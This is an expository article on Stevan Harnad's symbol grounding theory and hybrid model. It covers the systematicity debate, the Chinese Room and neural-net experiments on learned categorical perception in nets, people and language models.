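# Stevan Harnad's hybrid symbolic–connectionist model

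## Symbols or neural nets: the dispute around 1990

Stevan Harnad's hybrid model is a theory of how the symbols in a mind get their meaning. It holds that the basic symbols are names for kinds of things that the senses can tell apart. A learning mechanism such as a neural net links each name to its kind, and every other symbol gets its meaning from combinations of those names. Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton University and the founding editor of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, developed the model in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition* (1992), and "Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets" (1993), a position paper that drew thirteen commentaries in the journal *Think*.

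Harnad was responding to a dispute between two general theories of thinking. Computationalism is the view that thinking is running a symbol system, whatever the hardware. Connectionism is the view that thinking is the activity of networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. Around 1990, each theory had supporters who hoped it alone could explain all of cognition.

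### Thinking as symbol manipulation

A symbol system is a set of tokens (marks on paper, holes in a tape, events in a computer) together with rules for manipulating them. The shapes of the tokens are arbitrary. The word "cat", for example, looks nothing like a cat. The rules refer only to those shapes, so a machine can apply them without any information about what the tokens stand for. The hardware is irrelevant, since a program is the same symbol system whether a computer runs it or a clerk works through it with a pencil. It must also be possible to interpret the whole system consistently as meaning something, which is why such systems are of interest.

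That last requirement is hard to meet. In propositional logic, one can swap "and" with "or" throughout and still have a coherent interpretation, provided one also swaps "true" with "false". Harnad uses such pairs, which logicians call duals, to show how rare this is. Swapping "or" with "if" instead would probably leave no coherent interpretation. The definition also excludes many things that merely behave regularly. A thermostat turns the furnace on below 70 degrees, which we can describe as following a rule. But Harnad does not count it as symbolic, because nothing in it spells out the rule in tokens that could be recombined with others.

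Harnad rejects computationalism, but his account of why people believed in it is generous. Programs could already play chess, solve problems and describe scenes, and their makers could explain how they did it, which psychologists and neuroscientists could not yet do for people. Work on the foundations of mathematics had shown that some symbol system is formally equivalent to just about any physical process, so nothing the brain does seemed out of reach in principle. Computationalism also offered an explanation for the mind/body problem, the old difficulty of seeing how a thought could be a physical state. If a mental state is a state of the right program, we cannot find the thought in the particular matter running the program because that matter is not what makes it a thought.

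Harnad objected that the programs of the time could do only "toy" fragments of what people can do. Programmers had no principled way to scale them up, and the rules looked ad hoc.

### Thinking as the activity of a net

A neural net consists of units, each with a number called its activation, and connections, each with a number called its weight. In a typical net a unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

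a_j = f( Σ_i w_ij · a_i )

Here a_j is the activation of unit j and w_ij is the weight of the connection from unit i to unit j. Activation spreads from the input units, often through intermediate "hidden" units, to the output units. To train the net, the trainer gives it an example, compares the output with the correct answer and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many examples, the weights store what the net has learned, and it gives good answers without anyone having written a rule for it.

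David Rumelhart and James McClelland, whose two edited volumes on "parallel distributed processing" made the approach popular in 1986, built a net that turned English verbs into their past tenses. They wanted a single mechanism to cover both the regular forms and exceptions such as "went". The net took each verb as a pattern of activity over a very large number of small phonetic features.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, built a general theory on models of this kind. He placed the exact laws of thought at a "subsymbolic" level, below that of words and concepts. In his theory, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Rules stated in terms of concepts only approximately summarize much finer numerical events. He thought it far from clear that nets had the computational power for high-level cognitive tasks.

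The case for nets also drew on facts about brains. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) cite an estimate that any mental process lasting less than a second can involve only about 100 sequential steps, whereas conventional programs typically need millions. Nets do much of their work in parallel. They also cope better with damage. A damaged net that stores similar items as similar patterns may still retrieve something close in meaning to the right item, while a damaged conventional memory loses the item.

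### The systematicity argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. The paper starts from a premise both camps accept, that the mind has inner states that represent the world. The camps disagree about whether those states have parts.

Systematicity is the property that whoever can think or say one thing can also think or say its structural variants. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary", for example, also understands "Mary loves John". Someone who had learned English from a phrase book might understand only one of these sentences, but no native speaker would. Thought is systematic too, since understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals: one that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the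 triangle can generally also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

So regular a pattern calls for an explanation, and they see only one on offer. The two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and each part contributes the same meaning to both. A mind that can build one of them therefore has what it needs to build the other. But representations with parts, together with processes that respond to how the parts are arranged, amount to a symbol system. (Fodor and Pylyshyn are laxer than Harnad on one point. His definition of 1990 requires that the rules themselves exist as strings of tokens, while they allow a machine to have its rules wired in.)

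They argue that a net has nothing comparable. Suppose one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The net then passes from "A and B" to "A", which is a valid inference. But the "A and B" node does not contain the "A" node in the way that the written expression "A and B" contains the letter A. Nodes only make one another more or less active. A net could therefore have a node for "John loves Mary" but none for "Mary loves John", depending on how someone wired or trained it.

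One repair is to represent the thought with several features, such as John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object. But the thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would then activate exactly the same features as the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer features would distinguish the two, but the net would need about as many of them as the language has sentences. Within the net, John-as-subject is also no more related to John-as-object than to any other feature, so the systematicity of thought remains unexplained.

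One sure way to give a net systematicity is to build a symbol system from its units and connections, much as engineers build one from transistors. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to this, but they argue that the symbol system then explains the thinking, while the net explains only what that system runs on. Their dilemma for connectionists is that connectionism is false as a theory of the mind if nets lack systematicity, and no rival to computationalism if nets have it because they implement a symbol system.

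A net that happened to handle both sentences would not satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn, who want a theory on which it is no accident that the two abilities go together. Several researchers built nets that they or others offered as answers, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it unclear whether those nets met the challenge.

Chater and Oaksford replied that nets can hold structured representations, and pointed to existing attempts to make them do so. They then accepted the charge that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. Their example is a method of adding two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first until the second reaches 0. The method is faultless as symbol manipulation, but it needs a million steps to add a million to a million, and most people can do that sum in under a second.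 The speed of the hardware thus rules out a theory about the program. This seems right, even if the figure of 100 steps is off by a factor of ten or a hundred, as they concede it may be. But by defending the study of nets this way, they gave up the hope that nets could do without symbols. Smolensky kept that hope, and for him a discovery that nets merely implement exact symbolic programs would be a defeat.

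In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, David Chalmers objected that if Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument worked, it would apply to every net, including nets that implement a symbol system, which they agree are possible. This objection counts against any claim that nets cannot be systematic, but it is weaker against the claim that being a net does not explain why minds are always systematic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn left neural nets a modest role in any mental processes that consist of drawing statistical inferences, though they doubted there were many. Harnad's model gives nets a similar role, but he considers it much more important than Fodor and Pylyshyn did.

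### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

Harnad accepts that thought is systematic and that the neural nets of the time were not. He disagrees with computationalism about meaning, and his argument starts from the Turing Test, which a candidate passes if it is indistinguishable from a person in written conversation. Harnad imagines the conversation lasting a lifetime, as with a pen pal. Computationalists hold that a computer that passed this test in Chinese would understand Chinese.

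In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined running a computer program himself. He sits locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book for combining them by shape alone. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. If running the program were enough for understanding on any hardware, Searle should understand Chinese, because he is the hardware. The argument depends on the assumption that the choice of hardware doesn't matter, which had also seemed to solve the mind/body problem.

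Searle denies only that symbol manipulation by itself guarantees meaning, a narrower claim than the one often attributed to him. Powers and Flach, in *Special section on 'Symbolism versus Connectionism'*, quote him as allowing that computers may think and that things other than brains may think. The best-known objection, the Systems reply, grants that the man understands nothing and attributes the understanding to the whole system of man, rules and symbols. In the version that Harnad reports, Searle memorises the rules, which leaves no larger system outside him. This will not persuade someone who believes that a second understanding could exist in the same head without Searle knowing.

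Harnad's own example, which does not depend on what anyone in a room would experience, is learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings, never to what any of them means. Harnad calls this difficult for someone learning Chinese as a second language. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts under conditions not much better, but they could draw on a first language and on their experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary. He offers no proof, though it is hard to see where the learner would start.

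A purely symbolic mind would be in the position of that second learner. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to an outside interpreter. Readers supply the meaning of the words in a book, but the meaning of their own thoughts cannot depend on further readers, or the explanation would never end. Harnad limited the problem to theories of the mind, since an automated dictionary can be useful without understanding its entries. Still, he suspected that the lack of grounding was behind some of the odder failures of the programs of his day, such as one that could answer sensible questions about a scene but did not "know" that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room.

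Computationalists answered that the symbols could be connected to the world "in the right way", with cameras and the like. Harnad replies that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition, since it includes picking out the things a symbol refers to from everything that reaches the senses. He therefore proposes a harder test, the Total Turing Test, in which a candidate must be indistinguishable from a person both in conversation and in all its dealings with physical objects. It has to recognise, sort and handle the things it talks about in ways that fit what it says. In Harnad's view this fit fixes what the symbols mean. It does not settle whether the candidate has any experience, which he believes only the candidate can know.

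Harnad uses these arguments against both camps. He grants Fodor and Pylyshyn that thought needs systematicity, so a net that can only recognise and label things falls short of a mind. But any system that acquires systematicity becomes a symbol system and so faces the grounding problem. A connectionist who fully met the 1988 challenge would still have to explain meaning. Harnad adds that Searle's argument may also apply to nets. If a net simulated on an ordinary computer can do everything a real one can, connectionism may be just a family of learning programs, which Searle could carry out by hand without understanding anything. Harnad's model therefore starts with sense organs and other physical processes that no program can replace, and uses nets to connect their output to names.

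## Harnad's proposal: neural nets that connect objects to names

Harnad built his model from the bottom up, starting with the sense organs. When someone looks at a horse, light from it forms a pattern on the retina, which Harnad calls the horse's sensory projection. The eye is a transducer, a device that converts one form of physical energy into another. In a robot, a camera would serve the same purpose. Harnad calls these processes analog, meaning that they are physical processes better described by differential equations than by rules for manipulating symbols. In *Harnad responds*, a reply to the computer scientist Vasant Honavar, he contrasts a real planetary system, which is analog, with a computer simulation of one, which is not.

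### From sensory copies to names

The system forms an iconic representation from the projection, an internal analog copy that preserves the projection's shape. It can use two such copies to discriminate, which means judging whether two things are the same or different, and how alike they are. In the simplest case, it lays one copy over the other and registers how well they match. No inner observer has to look at the copies. Memory isn't much of a problem, since the two things appear together or in quick succession. Solid objects are harder, because a horse casts a different shape on the retina each time it turns. Harnad thought analog processes could handle this too, for instance by rotating an internal copy of a three-dimensional shape.

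Discrimination is a relative judgment, whereas identification is absolute because the system has to name a thing's kind regardless of what else is in view. Someone could see that two animals are very alike without knowing what either one is.

Iconic copies can't identify things. Each sight of a horse produces a new copy, and the copies of horses shade gradually into those of mules and donkeys. If the system kept one copy as a standard, it would still need a way to decide how closely, and in which respects, a new copy must match it to count as a copy of a horse, which is the problem the standard was meant to solve. Harnad allowed that copies might be enough if wide gaps separated every kind of thing from every other, but in our world they don't.

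The system therefore has to reduce the copy to its invariants, the features or combinations of features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things they could be confused with. Harnad calls the result a categorical representation. The features it needs depend on the alternatives the system has encountered. For example, having four legs distinguishes horses from ostriches but not from donkeys.

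People are born with some of these feature detectors, but they must learn most of them, since evolution could hardly have equipped them for every category they would need. Harnad holds that this learning must be supervised, meaning that there is a right and a wrong way to sort things and that the learner somehow senses the consequences of getting it wrong. In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (1993), he imagines a world in which people live on mushrooms. Some are edible and some mildly poisonous, and at first they all look the same. Someone who eats the wrong kind gets sick, and someone who avoids the right kind goes hungry while a friend eats well. These mistakes gradually train the learner to notice the features that matter. Similarity alone would not be enough to sort the mushrooms, because a poisonous one may look more like an edible one than two edible ones look like each other.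 The learned features are also provisional, since they may fail if the learner moves to a new forest, and the training then has to start again.

Neural nets suit this task because they learn from correction. A net can take an iconic copy as input and produce a name as output, adjusting its weights whenever the name is wrong. Harnad calls the name an elementary symbol. It is arbitrary, like any word, but by itself it is only a label. A system that produces "horse" whenever it sees one cannot yet state that something is a horse, because it cannot combine the name with anything else.

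### A robot's first zebra

The last layer consists of strings of names that state category membership, in the form "An X is a Y that is Z". Harnad's standard example is "zebra = horse & stripes".

Suppose a robot has learned to identify horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra or encountered the word. Someone gives it the string, and it stores it. Later a zebra walks past, and the robot forms an iconic copy of the projection its camera receives. Its horse detector finds the invariants of horses in that copy, and its stripe detector finds those of stripes. The robot now has both names on the right-hand side of the string, "horse" and "stripes", so it can apply the name on the left, "zebra". It has identified the first zebra it has seen, without having made any mistakes about zebras beforehand. In the mushroom world, a description like this could keep the learner from getting sick as often.

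The Chinese word for "zebra" combines the characters for "stripe" and "horse", so a Chinese–Chinese dictionary contains much the same string. Someone with only the dictionary would look up one word after another without ever reaching a meaning, but the robot can stop at "horse" and "stripes" because it can pick out horses and stripes in the world. In Harnad's terms, "zebra" inherits the grounding of the names that define it.

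The example leaves out some difficulties. A plain horse in front of a striped tent would set off both detectors, so the "&" has to mean that the same object has both features. And if the robot had seen only plain horses, its horse detector might rely on a plain coat and so reject the zebra. Harnad conceded that the symbolic part of the model needed much more analysis than the vague idea of joining names with words like "and".

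Harnad claimed that some names must be elementary symbols, but not that "horse" is one of them, and he did not know how many a language would need. The elementary names also need not be permanent. People might first apply the word "gold" to any shiny yellow metal and later discover fool's gold, which would force them to find better features. Harnad thought the old features would still have been close enough to ground the word until then.

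Harnad concluded that "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all" probably have to be available innately, as basic constraints of logic and grammar, rather than learned from examples as "horse" is. A learner seems to need something like "and" already to notice that a category depends on two features together. So Harnad did not think that everything in the mind comes from the senses.

The computer scientist David Touretzky thought that the senses could ground "red" and "striped" directly, but not "horse", which he regarded as a conceptual category. Harnad asked what evidence supported this division. People can sort horses as well as they can sort striped things, and he saw no obvious reason to think they do so in a radically different way. He suggested that stripe detectors might be largely innate, while horse detectors have to be learned with some labor.

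### The second constraint

In an ordinary symbol system, only syntax limits how symbols combine. Harnad believed that a grounded system has a second constraint, because each elementary symbol is connected to a categorical representation. Unlike the symbol's name, which has an arbitrary shape, this representation gets its shape from the things the symbol refers to. A string of symbols must therefore fit what its parts refer to, as well as the syntax. Harnad thought that symbols also influence perception, since learning to sort and name things changes how alike they look, an effect known as categorical perception.

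Harnad recognised that a system with both constraints may no longer be a symbol system in the strict sense, and he compared it to a dedicated computer, built for a particular job. This concession is significant because he had included symbols to give the model systematicity, and he had not shown that a doubly constrained system would still have it. In 1990 he knew of no formal analysis of such systems, and in *Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets* (1993) he admitted that he could not say much about them.

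Boyle (1993), in *Transduction and Degree of Grounding*, objected that the second constraint might have no effect. A computer could use pictures as symbols, for example by storing a photograph of a horse as a bitmap, a grid of dots, that serves as its symbol for horses. This symbol is not arbitrary, since it looks like a horse. But computers act on symbols by pattern matching: when a symbol matches the condition of a rule, the computer carries out the rule's action. The program would run just as well if a meaningless squiggle replaced the bitmap in both the symbol and the rule, so the resemblance to a horse makes no difference to what the computer does. If Harnad's robot also handles its names by pattern matching, the invariants beneath them make no difference either, and the robot is a conventional computer with an unusual input device.

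Boyle wanted symbols to act through their own shapes. He proposed using the categorical representations as the symbols and letting them interact by superposition, much as Harnad's iconic copies do when the system lays one over another.

Harnad replied that the mix of analog processing and pattern matching in a successful robot was an empirical question. He would count any robot that passed the Total Turing Test as grounded, and he saw no further degrees of grounding to worry about. He thought Searle would call superposition "speculative neurophysiology". But Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism* in the same issue of *Think*, applied that phrase to Harnad's own proposal, so the objection is a poor reason to prefer Harnad's mechanism to Boyle's.

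Given Harnad's definition of grounding, this reply settles whether the robot's symbols are grounded, but it does not explain what the second constraint does. Harnad only repeats that the names inherit it. He could have pointed out that the invariants determine which things the robot calls horses, and therefore which strings are true when the robot checks them against the world. That would affect the robot's behaviour, but not how it gets from one string to the next, which is what Boyle asked about. Harnad seems to have seen the gap, because in his answer to Touretzky that year he called how grounding influences the combination of symbols "the crucial question" about the mechanism.

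### What kind of hybrid

Harnad called his model an analog/symbolic hybrid, not a connectionist/symbolic one. He was replying to Bringsjord (1993), whose *People Are Infinitary Symbol Systems* read the model as a neural net with a symbol system on top and argued that there was nothing to combine, because neural nets and symbol systems are formally equivalent. Harnad didn't much care whether the net was a physical network or a simulation on an ordinary computer, provided it could learn categories on a human scale. But he considered the analog sensory projection essential, and thought a digital approximation could no more replace it than it could replace the world.

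Elsewhere that year Harnad described the hybrid as three-way, with an analog part for sensing, a connectionist part for learning categories and a symbolic part for combining names. He added that the connectionist part was a placeholder for any mechanism able to learn the invariants. He insists, however, that sensing must be analog and that combining names takes symbols.

He denied, however, that the model divides into separate modules. He held that a thought is activity in the analog copies, the nets and the symbols together, and that none of these is a mind that receives data from the others. Computationalists also expected a thinking machine to have cameras and limbs, but they pictured a symbolic module that did all the thinking and only exchanged data with this equipment. Harnad likened this module to a little person inside the head who receives reports from the senses. He also gave the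 nets no meanings of their own. Smolensky had treated a pattern of activity in a net as a concept, but for Harnad a net is only a feature detector, and concepts involve much more of the system.

An engineer could still draw the model as three boxes and copy the string "zebra = horse & stripes" from the robot to an office computer. Harnad argues that the string would have no meaning there, because the office computer cannot recognise a horse. This seems right if one accepts his account of grounding. It is less clear whether the parts are also inseparable in how they work. If the symbolic part runs on pattern matching alone, as Boyle suspected, it would go through the same steps with or without the other parts.

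### Games, goodness and the peekaboo unicorn

Harnad knew that philosophers had been objecting to this kind of theory for 300 years. Their main objection is that most categories have no invariants, especially sensory ones. Ludwig Wittgenstein could find no property common to all games and concluded that we classify them by vague "family resemblances". Goodness seems even less likely to have a sensory invariant, since a good meal and a good proof look nothing alike. Membership in some categories, such as "big", is a matter of degree. Appearances can also mislead, since a horse with painted stripes may look like a zebra but is not one.

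Harnad answers by taking what he calls the roboticist's stance. A roboticist who wants to match human performance has to explain how people sort things into games and non-games, not discover what a game really is, and can set aside cases that people cannot sort or agree on. For the remaining cases, Harnad argues that people must be relying on sensory invariants, or on names that lead back to such invariants, since their success would otherwise be inexplicable. The fact that nobody can say what the invariants are proves little, because introspection doesn't show us how we recognise things. The invariants also need not be simple. One might be the presence of either of two features, the absence of a feature, or a relation that becomes apparent only after a lot of processing.

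This is a fair answer to Wittgenstein's armchair argument, but it makes the existence of invariants almost trivial. If either/or features count, any finite set of examples that people can tell apart has an invariant, even if it is only a long list of the members' appearances. The important question is whether a learner with limited experience could find features that also sort new cases correctly. Harnad accepted that this was empirical and that nobody had tested it yet.

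Harnad relied on definitions for words that are remote from the senses. His most extreme case is the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone turns their senses or a measuring instrument on it. He argues that we still understand this description, though nobody could ever observe such a creature, as long as "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in it are grounded. If so, a word can have a meaning without any sensory invariants of its own. But the example makes it even harder to say what the second constraint amounts to, because it is unclear which strings grounding rules out if it permits this one.

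Harnad placed goodness, truth and beauty higher up in the same hierarchy of definitions, insofar as they are objective, but left defining them as an exercise for the reader. This is the weakest part of his reply, because philosophers have long searched for such definitions without agreeing on any.

### Five ways the model could fail

Harnad ended his 1993 position paper by listing ways in which his proposal could be wrong:

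1. Neural nets might be unable to learn categories on a human scale, while some other learning mechanism succeeded. Nets would then have no essential role, but the basic design would be the same.
2. That other mechanism might work without producing categorical perception. The effect would then be a mere by-product, and would tell us nothing about how symbols and sensory copies constrain each other.
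3. It might be impossible, for children or for evolution, to learn abstract categories on the basis of sensory ones. The whole model would fail, leaving the rather mysterious view that symbols and their meanings are innate in origin, which Noam Chomsky and Fodor did not find improbable.
4. Neural nets might pass the Total Turing Test without any symbols. There would be nothing left to ground, and the connectionists would be right about all of cognition.
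5. Sensors might turn out to be trivial after all, so that a powerful symbol system could pass the Total Turing Test with just a few of them attached. The computationalists would then be right. Either Searle would have had a second mind that understood Chinese without his knowing it, or his running of the program by hand would not have counted.

Outcomes 1 and 2 would do the model little harm, since Harnad regarded the net as replaceable. The other three would each remove something he considered essential. Bringsjord complained that the list omitted his own view, that people are symbol systems more powerful than any computer and could function without senses. In his reply to Honavar, Harnad added the possibility that very little of what underlies thought is computation, which would make symbols, grounded or not, largely irrelevant. He guessed that none of the alternatives, including his own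 model, would prove to be the final answer. He expected that forms of analog processing nobody had yet thought of would play a large part, perhaps with more emphasis on movement than on perception.

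## Can neural nets do the job? The experiments

Harnad's model needs a learning mechanism that can connect sensory projections to names, and he proposed neural nets. He and several colleagues tested the nets on small problems, looking in particular for an effect that psychologists had found in people.

### Categorical perception

The wavelength of light changes smoothly across a rainbow, but people see bands of colour. Two yellows look more alike than a yellow and a green, even when the wavelengths in each pair are equally far apart. Speech sounds show a similar effect. "Ba" and "pa" differ in how soon the voicing starts, and a synthesizer can vary that delay smoothly, yet listeners hear "ba" up to a certain point and "pa" beyond it. Harnad (2003) points out in *Categorical Perception* that they can tell one "ba" from another, but the difference seems much smaller than an equal difference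 across the boundary. In this effect, called categorical perception, members of the same category seem more alike, and members of different categories less alike, than their physical differences predict.

Psychologists first explained the speech effect by the way people speak, since the mouth cannot produce a sound between "ba" and "pa". But infants who cannot yet talk also show the effect, and so do chinchillas.

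Harnad took categorical perception as a clue to grounding because it links two abilities that could have been independent. In his model, people judge how alike two things are by comparing iconic copies, and they name things by their invariants. Categorical perception suggests that learning to sort things changes how alike they look, which would not happen if naming had no influence on the copies. The effect also produces compact regions of similar-looking things, which would be easy to name. Colours and speech sounds are poor examples for a theory of learning, however, because evolution seems to have produced most of the effect in those cases, so Harnad needed to know whether learning alone could produce it.

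### Eight lines

In *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets* (1991), Harnad, Hanson and Lubin trained nets to sort eight "lines" of increasing length into "short" (lines 1 to 4) and "long" (lines 5 to 8). Each net had 8 input units and 2 to 12 hidden units.

The input was a string of eight numbers, in one of six codes. In the place code, line 4 was 00010000. In the thermometer code it was 11110000, which is more analog because lines of similar length share most of their active units, much as they would on a retina. The "coarse" version of each code let some activity spill into neighbouring units. A third version of each added lateral inhibition, which damps the neighbours of an active unit, sharpening edges.

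The experimenters first trained the net to reproduce its input on 8 output units, which gave it a way to tell the lines apart before it had any categories. They then added a ninth output unit for the name and trained the net to both reproduce and name each line. For each code, they trained 50 nets on the first task and used each as the starting point for 10 nets on the second.

They compared distances between lines before and after the second stage. The distance between lines X and Y depends on the activations, x_k and y_k, that the two lines produce in each hidden unit k:

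d(X, Y) = √( Σ_k (x_k − y_k)² )

The following numbers are invented, for a net with three hidden units:

| | Before learning the names | After learning the names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line 3 ("short") | (0.1, 0.2, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.5) |
| Line 4 ("short") | (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.5) |
| Line 5 ("long") | (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) | (0.7, 0.8, 0.8) |
| Distance from 3 to 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Distance from 4 to 5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

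At first, line 4 is as far from line 3 as from line 5. After the net learns the names, the two short lines (3 and 4) are closer together, and a wide gap separates them from line 5, which is long. The real nets showed this pattern with all six codes.

Harnad and colleagues then looked for an explanation. The effect did not depend on squeezing eight lines into too few hidden units, because it was still there with 12, more than the number of inputs. Most nets with 2 hidden units failed to learn the task at all. Nor did the effect come only from training the nets for longer than necessary, since a smaller version was present as soon as a net could separate the two categories. However, when they compared nets that had only learned to reproduce lines with separate nets that had learned both tasks, the effect was much smaller and did not appear with every code. Much of the warping therefore seems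 to depend on where the first stage of training had left the lines.

By following the nets with 3 hidden units, whose activations can be plotted as points in a cube, they found three causes:

1. Activations cannot go below 0 or above 1. Learning to reproduce the lines pushes them as far apart as possible within the cube, often into its corners, so the net can then group some of them only by moving them closer together.
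2. The code affects where the lines start. With the more analog codes, similar lines stay near each other, and a flat plane can usually separate short from long at once. With the place codes the lines may be scattered, and the net has to move them until a plane fits. Some nets never managed this.
3. The learning rule pushes each line away from the separating plane, and pushes hardest on the lines closest to it.

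In their later work, they counted the movement needed to make room for a plane as a separate cause and treated the code as modifying the effect.

These tasks were much simpler than recognising a horse. The experimenters had coded the lines by hand, so the nets received no sensory projection, and the thermometer code already contained the similarities that an eye would have to supply. The nets only had to find one cut-off on one dimension, and they did nothing with the names afterwards. In 1992, Harnad listed scaling up and combining names among the open questions.

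Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, repeated the experiment with twelve lines and three categories, to check that the effect did not depend on having only two categories or on the ends of the scale. The results were much the same. They also taught some nets the names of only the outermost lines in each category, and tested them on the lines in between. A net with the plain place code got the untrained lines wrong, while one with the coarse thermometer code got them right. This supports Harnad's emphasis on analog input, because a learner is of little use if its invariants fail on new cases. But the test required only generalisation between familiar lines, which is the easiest kind.

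### Learned categories in people

In *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* (2019), Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues tested whether people show the same effect. They taught participants to sort unfamiliar black-and-white textures into "Kalamites" and "Lakamites". Each texture was a random arrangement of six types of small patch, and each type came in two versions. In the easier condition, the versions of five types depended on the category, and in the harder condition only four did. Participants had 400 trials, with feedback after each. In the second of two experiments, they also rated how different 40 pairs of textures looked, from 1 to 9, before and after training.

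Of the 41 participants, 18 learned the categories during training, 15 did not, six sorted the textures well from the start, and two wavered. Among the learners, ratings for pairs from different categories rose by 1.8 points on average. Ratings for pairs from the same category fell by 0.4, which was not statistically significant. Neither change was significant among those who failed to learn. The nets had shown both compression and separation, but the main effect in people was separation.

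People might rate things as more different just because the things now have different names. Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues therefore also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. About 150 to 220 milliseconds after a texture appeared, a response at the back of the head became smaller, but only in the learners. This early response is usually associated with perception. The worry about names applies less to experiments that measure how well people can tell things apart. For example, in *Haptic Categorical Perception of Shape*, blindfolded participants learned to sort objects by touch and became better at distinguishing objects on opposite sides of the category boundary.

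We can be less sure that learning caused the whole difference between the two groups, because the experimenters didn't assign people to be learners. Even before training, the learners rated pairs from different categories about one point further apart than pairs from the same category, while the others' ratings showed no significant difference. Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues attribute this to learning from mere exposure during the first ratings. People who could already see the difference between the categories may also have found the task easier.

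In *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, Thériault, Pérez-Gay, Harnad and colleagues tried to predict when learning categories should change perceived similarity. Their nets also learned to reproduce the inputs and then to name them, but each input had between 10 and 100 two-valued features, only some of which depended on the category. When many features depended on it, the first stage had already separated the categories, so learning the names changed little. They compare this to someone who has seen hundreds of cats and cars and needs only to be told which is which. With fewer relevant features, learning the names generally produced more separation between categories and more compression within them, although separation weakened again when very few relevant features were left.

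The 2019 experiment doesn't fit this prediction well. Separation was larger in the easier condition, with five relevant features, than in the harder one, with four (2.2 points against 1.4), and only the easier condition produced significant compression. This is weak evidence against the model, since the experimenters tried just one set of features at each level and some patches may have been easier to notice than others. But it means the nets are better at reproducing the effect found in people than at matching its size.

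### What the effect is evidence of

Damper and Harnad found that many kinds of neural net produce categorical perception, and suggested that any sufficiently powerful general learning system might do so. This helps the model because the effect does not depend on one particular learning rule. But if nearly every learner shows categorical perception, finding it in both people and nets is weak evidence that they learn in the same way.

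A mathematical explanation of why the effect is so common comes from Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*. Suppose that x is an item's position on a scale running from one category to another, P(y|x) is the probability that the item belongs to category y, and P′(y|x) is how fast that probability changes with x. They define a quantity that measures how much a small step along the scale matters for the category:

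F_cat(x) = Σ_y P′(y|x)² / P(y|x)

A small step in the input has almost no effect on the answer deep inside a category, and the most effect at or near the boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that in a wide net with a little noise, the best possible learning makes the net's own sensitivity to small steps follow this pattern. The net therefore spreads items out near the boundary, where noise could easily change the answer, and packs them together deep inside a category.

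They tested this on handwritten digits, using a net with two hidden layers of 256 units each and 31 images that gradually turned a 4 into a 9. After training, the net was most sensitive near the point where its answer switched from 4 to 9. The theory assumes that the net adapts to the true distribution of the data, not to a limited set of examples, but the digit results suggest that it holds more widely. Harnad and his colleagues had noticed in 1991 that their nets separated the categories much more than the task seemed to require. On this account, the extra separation protects against noise. Categorical perception would then be a consequence of sorting things well. That makes it less likely that a good category learner could do without it, which Harnad had feared. The theory has no bearing on whether categorical perception also helps to ground symbols.

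Language models are a more awkward case. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) gave six small models sentences containing different numbers and measured the distances between the resulting activations. In all six, the activations for numbers on either side of 10 were further apart than the numbers' sizes predicted. The effect was larger at 100 and absent at 15. Yet only two of the models could reliably sort numbers into single-digit and multi-digit. The models also showed no such gap between hot and cold temperatures, a distinction that people make in words but that does not show in the numerals.

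In Harnad's account, learning to sort things warps their similarity. Cacioli's results suggest another source, the form of the input. "9" and "10" differ in length as well as in value, so some of the gap is already in the text, and it is debatable whether this counts as categorical perception. The hot/cold result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people do not agree on a boundary at 22°C and nothing in the sentences required the models to draw one.

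### From names to descriptions

*From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft* (2000) describes nets that Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad built to test the part of the model that does most to explain language, which none of the experiments above tested. In this part, a name learned from a description inherits the grounding of the words in that description. "Toil" is learning a category by trial and error, and "theft" is getting it from someone else's description.

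The nets had a "retina" of 49 units, which received images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles in various sizes and positions, as well as six input units for names and five hidden units. Their output had the same layout as their input. Ten nets first learned to respond to each image with the largest example of its shape, and then to name the shape as well. In the third stage, the nets received names without images. "Circle" and "square" were each paired with "symmetric", and "ellipse" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric", and the nets learned to reproduce both names in each pair. The experiment then tested whether a net given only an image would produce the new name.

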